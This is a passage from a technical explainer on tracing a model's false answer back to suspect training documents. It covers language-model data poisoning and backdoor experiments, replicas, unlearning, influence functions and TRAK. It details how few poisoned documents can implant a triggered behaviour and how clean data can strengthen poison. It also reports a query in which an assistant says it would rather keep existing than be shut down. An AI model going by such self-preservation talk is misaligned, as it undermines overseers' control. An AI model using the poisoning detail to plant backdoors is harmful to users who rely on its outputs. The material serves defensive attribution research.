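Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of a poisoned bias after fine-tuning. Their poison imitated website comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with the same share of poisoned tokens in each, and then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally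 strong at every size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%. A small replica would therefore have overstated how much of the bias survives in a larger finished model.

These experiments differ in behaviour, model size and training recipe, so it isn't clear why the trends conflict. An investigator doesn't know whether a small replica will overstate or understate the effect of the suspected documents, and so can't simply adjust its result up or down.

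### A dose-response series

Investigators can train a series of models instead of a single replica. In the invented case, they could build corpora of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. For each corpus, they would train models with 0, 4, 12, 40, 130 and 400 of the suspect documents, using several seeds at each dose and replacing the omitted documents with ordinary ones of the same length. They would then look for the threshold, the number of documents at which the false-answer rate rises clearly above that of the zero-dose models. Testing more doses near the threshold would locate it more precisely.

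If the threshold in the 100-billion-token corpus is 100 documents, the implications for the accused model depend on the threshold in the smaller corpus.

| Threshold at 10 billion tokens | Threshold at 100 billion tokens | Projection for 10 trillion tokens | Would 400 documents be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 50 | 100 | 400 | Borderline |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | No |

The projections assume that each tenfold increase in the corpus multiplies the threshold by the same factor. In the top row the factor is 1, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. In the bottom row it is 10, so only their share of the corpus matters. The projections are consistent with the accusation if the factor is below 2. But the investigators have measured one tenfold step and are projecting over two more, so testing a third corpus of a trillion tokens would be worth the cost.

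Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their data to describe how the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate depends on dataset size. In fine-tuning, that number grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is very slow growth. In pretraining, they found no dependence on dataset size. They caution that many formulas fit the same points, and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

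The investigators should vary model size and corpus size separately, since Hu and colleagues saw large differences from model size alone. They also need several seeds at low doses. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, they had the compute for only one run per dose. The success rate was 0.8% at a poison share of 0.01% but 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). They attributed the reversal to chance, and a threshold estimated from those runs would have been unreliable.

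Some kinds of damage have no threshold. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison lowers a model's general quality when there is no trigger. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted numbers. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if the training loss depends smoothly on the share of poison. A small share of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the distance. The models they trained did not fit a whole-number exponent, and both C and a grew with model size.

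When damage is proportional to the concentration of the suspect documents raised to a power a, a replica that holds them at 100 times their original concentration would exaggerate the damage 10,000 times if a were 2, but only 10 times if a were 0.5. Investigators who suspect this kind of harm have to measure a at several model sizes before they project a replica's results onto the accused model.

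### When clean data strengthens the poison

A replica trained on all 400 suspect documents and little clean data can wrongly clear them. The false answer may fail to appear in the replica, even at 100 times the original concentration, although the documents did cause it in the accused model. Experiments by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that this can happen.

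Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

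The extra training steps that come with more data do not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at a rate of at most 4%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate of German peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the examples poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

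The same pattern appeared in an image classifier. The poison was pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. After training on 500 of these, the classifier labelled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the effect depended on the kind of clean data added.

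Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. A penalty for changing the model favours linking German to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. Their formula for the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

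L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants c and a express how strongly the model resists linking the trait to the trigger and to the task. With their illustrative values (c = 1,500 and a = 50), 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is about 3% without clean data, 37% with 1,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. Cutting the clean data a hundredfold while keeping all the poison therefore halves the predicted effect.

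The same could happen in the invented case. Suppose the original corpus held 20,000 honest pages on the same subject without the suspicious phrase. These pages may have taught the accused model to give the false answer only when the phrase appeared. A 1% sample keeps about 200 of them. The replica might then fail to link the false answer to the phrase. If so, the investigators would see a low rate of false answers and wrongly conclude that the documents were not the cause.

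To guard against this, the investigators can keep all 20,000 honest pages in the replica along with the 400 suspect pages, and vary the number of honest pages in a separate dose-response series. Arbitrary text can't replace the honest pages. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared.

It is uncertain how far this applies to pretraining. Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned two small models, almost always with LoRA. They also found that adding clean data weakened the effect again once poison was so rare that batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In the accused model's training, a suspect document appeared only once every 25 billion tokens, so almost every batch had none.

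### Do small and large models respond alike to ordinary data?

There is better evidence that models of different sizes respond similarly to broad changes in their training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data mixtures. They measured each model's loss on six test sets, then checked whether the mixtures that helped or hurt the small models did the same for the largest.

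Losses of the 57-million-parameter models correlated highly with those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the smaller models took 175 times less computation to train. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker for the 40-million-parameter models on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. This matters for the invented case because the behaviour there is a wrong answer to a question.

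Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small image classifiers could identify influential training examples for larger ones. They used attribution scores to predict how models retrained on random subsets of the data would rank, then compared the prediction with the actual ranking. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores from the largest classifier reached a rank correlation of 0.21, and scores from classifiers 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. The small classifiers did almost as well as the largest one, but both correlations were low.

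High correlation across mixtures shows that small and large models rank changes to the data in a similar order, but a small model can still get the size of an effect wrong. An investigator needs the size of one effect, such as a fall from 62% to 1%. Khaddaj and colleagues also changed the whole mixture, whereas the 400 suspect documents are a few millionths of one per cent of the corpus.

### Repeating only the fine-tuning

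If the suspect documents were in the fine-tuning data, repeating that stage is close to a full test. Investigators need the same pretrained model and the same recipe, because small changes in the recipe can alter how many poisoned examples it takes to cause the behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) sixteenfold. The amount of clean data mattered much less, since the models needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

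Rerunning only the fine-tuning can lead an investigator to blame the wrong stage when the documents were in the pretraining data. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agents use. It appeared after fine-tuning on clean data, when its success rate in the largest model reached 92.0%, and it stayed near that level through two further stages of training. An investigator who tested the model after each stage would have seen the behaviour begin with fine-tuning, although every poisoned document was in the pretraining corpus. Rerunning the fine-tuning would probably have brought the backdoor back whichever examples were removed.

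### Continuing from a saved checkpoint

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If investigators know when each document entered training, they can load the last checkpoint from before the first suspect document and continue training without any of the suspect documents. This is a real removal experiment and takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but every run shares the randomness of the training before the checkpoint.

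How much training the investigators can skip depends on when the model first saw a suspect document. If the developer shuffled 400 of them evenly through the corpus, the first would arrive on average after about 0.25% of training, and the investigators would have to repeat nearly everything. Starting from the halfway point would take less computation, but the model would already have seen about 200 of the documents. If 200 are enough to teach the false answer, it would appear in both arms of the test and the documents would look harmless.

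Continued training is more useful for testing whether the suspected documents are enough to cause the behaviour, by adding them to a model that has never seen them. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. With a constant learning rate, the language-switching backdoor was strong at all three checkpoints after four poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean data made little difference.

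Four such batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, packed far more densely than an attacker could expect in a real corpus. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples to succeed when each poisoned batch contained more of them, and they suggest that the number of consecutive training steps containing poison also matters. Investigators should therefore spread the suspected documents through the continuation roughly as they were spread through the original run.

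The order of the data can matter too. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor when they came before the clean data, but not when they came after it. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

An even shorter form of continuation takes one training step on the suspect documents and checks how much the probability of the disputed text changes. Berdoz and colleagues used this test to compare attribution methods. On their Wikipedia model, a step on 20 random samples changed the probability of a passage by about 9%, and a step on the 20 samples their method ranked highest changed it by about 77%. On the much smaller Gutenberg corpus, a step on random samples changed the probability by 43%. Without a random comparison, an investigator could mistake such a change for evidence against the suspects.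 The test also measures only what happens when a model trains on the documents once more, not what would have happened if it had never trained on them.

### Unlearning in place of retraining

Machine unlearning avoids repeating any of the original training. Murata and colleagues took an image generator trained on all the data and fine-tuned it so that its responses on one group of training pictures moved towards those for the remaining data, with a penalty to keep its other behaviour unchanged. They then compared how well the original and edited generators explained a given picture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group in turn.

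They checked the results against models they retrained, and their method identified the main contributing group more reliably than similarity searches or scores for individual images did. They describe the edited generators as a computational approximation that does not guarantee the data's influence is gone.

The quality of the approximation varies for poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with poisoned examples. How well a method removed the poison's effects depended on the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

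Unlearning and retraining can also give different results when investigators have found only part of the poison. In *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), full retraining without the known poison healed only 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the same trigger from the undiscovered examples, while the paper's unlearning method healed 93.72%. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) also found that retraining performed poorly when investigators had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

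In the *Potion* experiments, unlearning repaired models better than retraining did. But retraining correctly showed that the suspected documents weren't necessary for the behaviour, which still appeared in models retrained without them. Unlearning can make the suspected documents look solely responsible, because it can also suppress the same behaviour caused by documents nobody has found.

Unlearning can also mislead investigators when the suspect documents had no effect. An edit that uses documents about a phrase may weaken whatever the model does with that phrase, regardless of the cause. The investigators should therefore apply the same edit with matched honest documents that contain the phrase. They should also test the unlearning method on small models they have retrained, including some that they know the documents did not affect. If the method lowers the false-answer rate in those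 unaffected models too, a drop in the accused model is not evidence against the 400 documents.

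## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removal without retraining?

An influence function is a formula that uses only the trained model and its training data to estimate the effect of removing a document. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning. Investigators calculate how the best parameters would start to change if one document had slightly less weight in training. They then assume that the parameters would keep changing at the same rate until the document's weight reached zero.

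### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(z_i; θ)

The gradient of the training loss J is zero at the parameters θ* that minimise it, so ∇J(θ*) = 0. If we add a small weight ε to the loss of one document z, the best parameters become θ(ε), which minimise J(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document by cancelling its existing term.

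The slope must also be zero at the new minimum:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

H is the Hessian, a square table that describes the curvature of the loss. For every pair of parameters, it records how quickly the slope along one changes as the other moves. The document's gradient acts as a push on the parameters, and the same push moves them further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for this by dividing the push by the curvature in each direction.

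The last step follows the movement to the behaviour measure B, which changes at the rate ∇B(θ*)ᵀ (dθ/dε). An earlier formula defined the effect of a suspect set as the behaviour with the documents minus the behaviour without them. With the same sign here,

influence of z = B(with z) − B(without z) ≈ −(1/N) ∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

A positive score means that the document supports the behaviour, so removing it should lower B. If B is the log-probability of the false answer (the natural logarithm of its probability), then B is the loss on that answer with its sign reversed. The two minus signs cancel:

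influence of z ≈ (1/N) ∇ℓ(false answer; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

A document's influence score is the query gradient (the gradient of the loss on the false answer under investigation) times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. The score is high when learning from the document would make that answer more likely.

Publications differ on the sign of influence scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score for a document whose removal would lower the model's confidence. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that Koh and Liang reported the effect of giving a document more weight, which reverses the sign. An investigator who confuses the two conventions will mistake documents that encouraged the behaviour for documents that discouraged it, and vice versa.

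### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose the training data are the four numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the model is a single number θ with the squared loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 2. The gradient of the loss on the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6, and the curvature is 1. If the behaviour measure is θ itself, its gradient is also 1, so

influence of the 8 ≈ −(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = 1.5

The formula predicts that θ will fall from 2 to 0.5 after the 8 is removed. Retraining on the three zeros gives 0.

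The prediction falls short because removing the 8 also removes the curvature it contributed. The exact fitted value is θ(ε) = (2 + 8ε)/(1 + ε). For a slight reweighting of ε = −0.01, this is 1.939, and the formula's linear estimate is 1.940. At full removal, where ε = −0.25, the two differ by 0.5. The formula still divides by the original curvature of 1, but with three of the four documents left, the curvature is 3/4. Dividing by the new curvature gives 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2, the true change.

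When k of N numbers are removed, the predicted change in their mean is always (N − k)/N of the true change. The error is therefore negligible if only one number in ten billion is removed. Removing an equally small fraction of a language model's training data can produce a larger error, because a few documents can supply most of the curvature in the directions they affect.

### Replacing the exact Hessian

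The 70-billion-parameter model in the invented case has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about ten billion terabytes, and inverting the table would take far more operations than it has entries.

Researchers first replace the Hessian, H, with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. This treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, and G never has negative curvature. They also add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the formula never divides by zero. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ becomes (G + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

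Influence methods also save computation by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse only once, then comparing the result with each document's gradient. Koh and Liang did this multiplication with an iterative method that never computes the full matrix. Each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often need thousands of iterations, and each new query requires repeating the process.

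Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), a method first devised to speed up training, is much faster when there are many queries. Consider a layer of the network that turns M input numbers into P output numbers, using M × P weights. For one token, the gradient for those weights is the product of two short lists: the M inputs, and P numbers that show how the loss would change if each output changed. K-FAC ignores any curvature that links different layers, and it assumes that the two lists vary independently. The layer's curvature then splits into two factors:

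G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

A is an M × M table of the average products of pairs of inputs, and S is a P × P table of the average products of pairs of output gradients. The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. Inverting A and S separately is enough to invert this product. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million.

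Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions of curvature that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared gradients in that direction. This corrects some of the error from assuming independence. EK-FAC stores 4 million more numbers for the example layer, one for each weight. Damping then only requires adding λ to each of these numbers.

### The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

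In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They wrote that the largest models on which influence functions had previously been used were image models with 300 million parameters.

With EK-FAC, the query side of the calculation took little compute, but scoring each training document still required its gradient. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 sequences whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's, which biases the search towards documents with similar wording. The other was to search an unfiltered sample of the corpus and compress the query gradients, so that hundreds of queries could share one pass through the data.

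In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would rather continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the most influential sequence was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. The larger models also generalised at a more abstract level in other tests, including programming and mathematics.

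Grosse and colleagues found that influence was concentrated but not confined to a few documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence scoring above 1. They concluded that the replies they studied came from the combined contributions of many sequences.

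They also found, surprisingly, that a training sequence had significant influence only if its wording related to the prompt came before its wording related to the reply. In the invented case, a suspect document might therefore score close to zero if it states the false claim before it mentions the phrase.

The study covered only pretrained models and only one type of layer within them. Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss some important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (parts of the network that work together on a task). They also didn't check their scores against retraining, which would have taken too much computation.

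### What has improved since

Later work has reduced the storage needed to keep gradients for reuse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient of one training example takes up 16 gigabytes, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). Their method uses EK-FAC to choose the most useful directions in the gradient, then stores one bit for each. With less than 16 kilobytes per example, it matched the accuracy of rival compression methods that used over 100 times as much storage. On models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, they measured accuracy against uncompressed influence scores. They compared the method with actual retraining only on GPT-2, where it predicted the results better than the other compression methods.

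Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether documents with high influence scores contain what the model learned from. They trained models of the GPT-2 type with and without every sentence that had a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or a specific fact, on training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. When the comparison confirmed that the model had learned the feature from those sentences, they checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature. The results varied with the feature, the model's size and the method.

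Their tests included K-FAC but not EK-FAC, because in their experience the eigenvalue correction had not clearly improved the results. They cite earlier work that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. An investigator who checks only the top of a ranking could easily miss the documents that taught the model a claim.

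### Objection: the model is not at a minimum

The derivation assumes that training found a single best set of parameters. Developers usually stop training before that point, and a large network has many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well. The Hessian can then be impossible to invert or have negative curvature, in which case the formula has no clear meaning.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates the difference between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

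| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | The formula starts from the trained parameters, and retraining starts from random ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones |
| Non-convergence gap | Further training would change an unfinished model even if nobody removed anything |
| Linearization error | The formula follows a straight line where the true path curves |
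| Solver error | The calculation only approximates the inverse |

The first three were the largest in every task they tried, from simple classifiers to a small language model. They do not come from errors in the arithmetic. Bae and colleagues argue that they arise because influence functions answer a different question, which they express as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) + ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

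θ_s stands for the parameters of the trained model, whether or not training reached a minimum. D_i measures how far the new predictions on training document i have moved from the trained model's predictions, and the last term penalises any change in the parameters. With ε = −1/N, the PBRF describes how the model would change if it had to perform worse on document z while keeping its predictions and parameters as close as possible to those of the trained model.

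Influence estimates match the PBRF well. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared predicted and measured changes in test loss after removing one example. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, no better than chance, but between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, and arguably more useful than retraining where the two differ only by the effect of training for longer.

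On this reply, the formula is still useful for finding suspicious documents, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour depended on them. To establish that, an investigator needs the model that training without those documents would have produced, which the PBRF does not describe.

The two answers can be far apart. Suppose a single parameter affects only prompts that contain the phrase. It starts at 0, and the 400 suspect documents push it to 1, where their loss is lowest. No other document affects it. At 1, every suspect document has a gradient of zero, so the formula gives each of them a score of zero. Continuing to train without them would also leave the parameter at 1. But if the investigators retrained from scratch without them, the parameter would stay at 0 and the false answer would never appear. Real parameters are shared among many documents, but a milder form of the problem remains,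 because a document that the model has learned almost perfectly has a small gradient and therefore tends to have a small score.

### Objection: damping changes the answer

In the hand example, damping of λ = 1 doubles the curvature the formula divides by, which reduces the predicted change from 1.5 to 0.75 on the same data. A larger λ makes the calculation more stable but increases the proximity gap. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

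The damping term λ could affect estimates for rare triggers in particular. If 400 documents in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens are the only ones that use some direction in the parameters, they add very little to the average curvature there. The damping would then probably be much larger than the curvature, and the formula would predict much too small a change. Investigators should calculate the scores with several values of λ and report whether the ranking of the suspects changes.

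### Objection: the estimates are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of influence estimates depended heavily on the network and how it was trained. In a tiny network, the rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network but 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet50. For the same small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

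On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the measurements used as the standard were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the full data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested measuring the effect of groups of images as a more reliable standard.

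Bae and colleagues reply that low correlations with retraining arise mostly because influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining, so the low correlations should not count as errors in the estimate. They also did not find the strong effect of depth that Basu and colleagues had reported. Their argument explains much of the disagreement, and the noise between training runs, described earlier, probably explains some of the rest. But it gives an investigator no reason to trust a score as a forecast of retraining. A good result for one prompt on one network is also weak evidence about other prompts or networks.

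### Objection: removing a group is not a small change

The usual way to estimate the effect of removing a group of documents is to add up their scores. Suppose the accused model gives the false answer a probability of 62%, and each of the 400 suspect documents has a score of 0.01. The scores add up to 4, so the formula predicts that removing the documents would divide the probability by e⁴, or about 55, leaving 1.1%. But the formula also predicts that adding a second copy of the documents would multiply the probability by 55, to about 34, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Its apparent support for the accusation is therefore unreliable.

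The sum fails this way because it extends a straight line too far, as in the hand example. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues saw the linearization error rise sharply as they removed more examples. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that a one-step Newton approximation was surprisingly accurate for groups. This method takes one step towards the new minimum using the curvature of the remaining data. In the hand example, it gives exactly 0. The study also found that in one of its tasks a group's influence grew with its size, but not with the average accuracy of its examples. A large total may therefore partly reflect the size of the suspect set.

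Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out another weakness, that a total near zero can mean either that every document has little influence or that some strongly support the behaviour while others strongly oppose it. They sort the documents into clusters with similar effects, restore the missing curvature and let the clusters count for more or less than their simple sum. This predicted the effect of removing a group more accurately than adding up scores. They tested it on small image classifiers and again used the PBRF as the standard, so their results do not show that the corrected estimate would predict retraining.

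### Scoring the 400 suspects

Investigators who already have a suspect set can skip the search, which took the most computation in the 2023 study. They need the gradients of 400 documents and of a comparison group, plus one approximation of the curvature. If the documents were in the pretraining data, they should calculate the scores on the model from the end of pretraining. Grosse and colleagues did this, and interpreted the scores as showing which sequences helped make the model able to give a reply, rather than why the finished assistant gave it.

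The rate of false answers does not change smoothly with the parameters, so investigators have to measure something like the log-probability of the answer instead. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one that differed only in the feature under study. In the invented case, the equivalent is the document's influence on the false answer minus its influence on the true answer to the same prompt. A document that only makes the model better at the subject should raise the log-probability of both answers, so most of that effect should cancel.

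As in a removal experiment, the investigators also need to score matched and random documents for comparison. If the suspected documents score far higher, this is evidence that the present model's tendency to give the false answer is tied to what they teach. That evidence justifies paying for retraining, and the scores can show which documents to remove first. If the suspected documents score no higher, they may still be responsible, because the model may have learned them so well that their gradients are small, or damping may have hidden their effect.

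Even a very high total does not establish that the suspect documents were necessary for the behaviour, since documents outside the suspect set may make the same claim. The total is also not the number of percentage points that removal would take off the 62%. A more defensible use is to calculate scores for reduced-scale replicas that the investigators have also retrained without the suspects, and check how well the scores predicted the measured changes. If they predicted the changes badly, they deserve little weight for the accused model, and even a good match is subject to the doubts about replicas discussed earlier.

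## How do TRAK and related methods score training documents?

Influence functions start from one finished model and estimate what removing a document would change. Another family of methods starts from retraining, and tries to learn how a model's behaviour depends on the contents of its training set, or to approximate that relationship with less computation.

### Learning the rule from many retrained models

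Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random subsets of a training set. For each classifier they recorded which images were in its subset and how confidently it labelled one particular test image. They then fitted a linear rule, called a datamodel, that predicts the second from the first:

predicted behaviour for subset S′ = w₀ + the sum of w_i over every document i in S′

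The rule has one weight w_i for each training document, which is how much the document's presence tends to add to the behaviour measure. It does not use the documents' content. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one answer depends on few documents.

Ilyas and colleagues fitted the weights to 300,000 small classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and measured outcomes was above 0.99. For half of the test images, the rule also helped them find fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data) whose removal was enough to make classifiers get the test image wrong.

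Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes all the models that a training recipe tends to produce, not one specific model. The larger obstacle is that an accurate fit can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, which nobody could afford for a large language model.

### TRAK: the same aim with a handful of models

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to get similar scores from a few trained models. It approximates the neural network by a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of its inputs. Statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression, and the approximation lets TRAK use that formula.

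The first step is to linearise the network. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer z, and let f = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of that answer. Near the trained parameters θ*, f follows roughly a straight line:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ (θ − θ*)

The network now behaves like a linear model whose inputs are gradients. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so the second step multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers or so. This compression approximately preserves the dot products between pairs of gradients, and the regression depends only on those.

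The third step applies the regression formula. The fourth averages the result over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, because one model's scores partly reflect its seed. The last step sets very small scores to zero. The complete formula for the score of training document i is

score of i = soft( [ (1/M) Σ φ_m(z)ᵀ (Φ_mᵀ Φ_m)⁻¹ φ_m(z_i) ] × [ (1/M) Σ (1 − p_m,i) ] ; λ )

where both sums run over the models m = 1 to M.

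| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The answer under investigation |
| z_i | Training document i |
| M | The number of trained models |
| φ_m(z) | The gradient of f for z in model m, after compression by a random matrix |
| Φ_m | A table with one row for each training document, holding its compressed gradient in model m |
| (Φ_mᵀ Φ_m)⁻¹ | A correction that gives less weight to directions in which many documents have large gradients |
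| p_m,i | The probability that model m gives to the correct output for document i |
| soft( · ; λ) | A function that moves every score towards zero by λ, and sets scores smaller than λ to exactly zero |

A positive score means the document supports the answer. The correction term does the same job as the inverse Hessian in an influence function. The factor (1 − p) shrinks the scores of documents the models have learned well, a weakness that influence functions share.

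TRAK shares two other weaknesses with influence functions. It relies on a linear approximation, and it scores a group of documents by adding up their individual scores.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether such scores predict the effects of retraining. Investigators retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, each often half of the full set. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores of the documents in it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' measured behaviour, averaged over many test answers. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets in their own tests, with five models per subset to reduce noise, and 2,000 test examples.

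In an invented example, a method scores four documents for a single false answer as A = 2.0, B = 1.0, C = 0.3 and D = −0.5. Investigators retrain on every pair of documents and measure how often the false answer appears, averaged over five models.

| Documents in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured rate | Measured rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 | 1 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
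| A, C | 2.3 | 2 | 44% | 4 | 4 |
| A, D | 1.5 | 3 | 51% | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.3 | 4 | 38% | 5 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.5 | 5 | 47% | 3 | 4 |
| C, D | −0.2 | 6 | 3% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n = 6 subsets,

LDS = 1 − (6 × 10) / (n (n² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 ≈ 0.71

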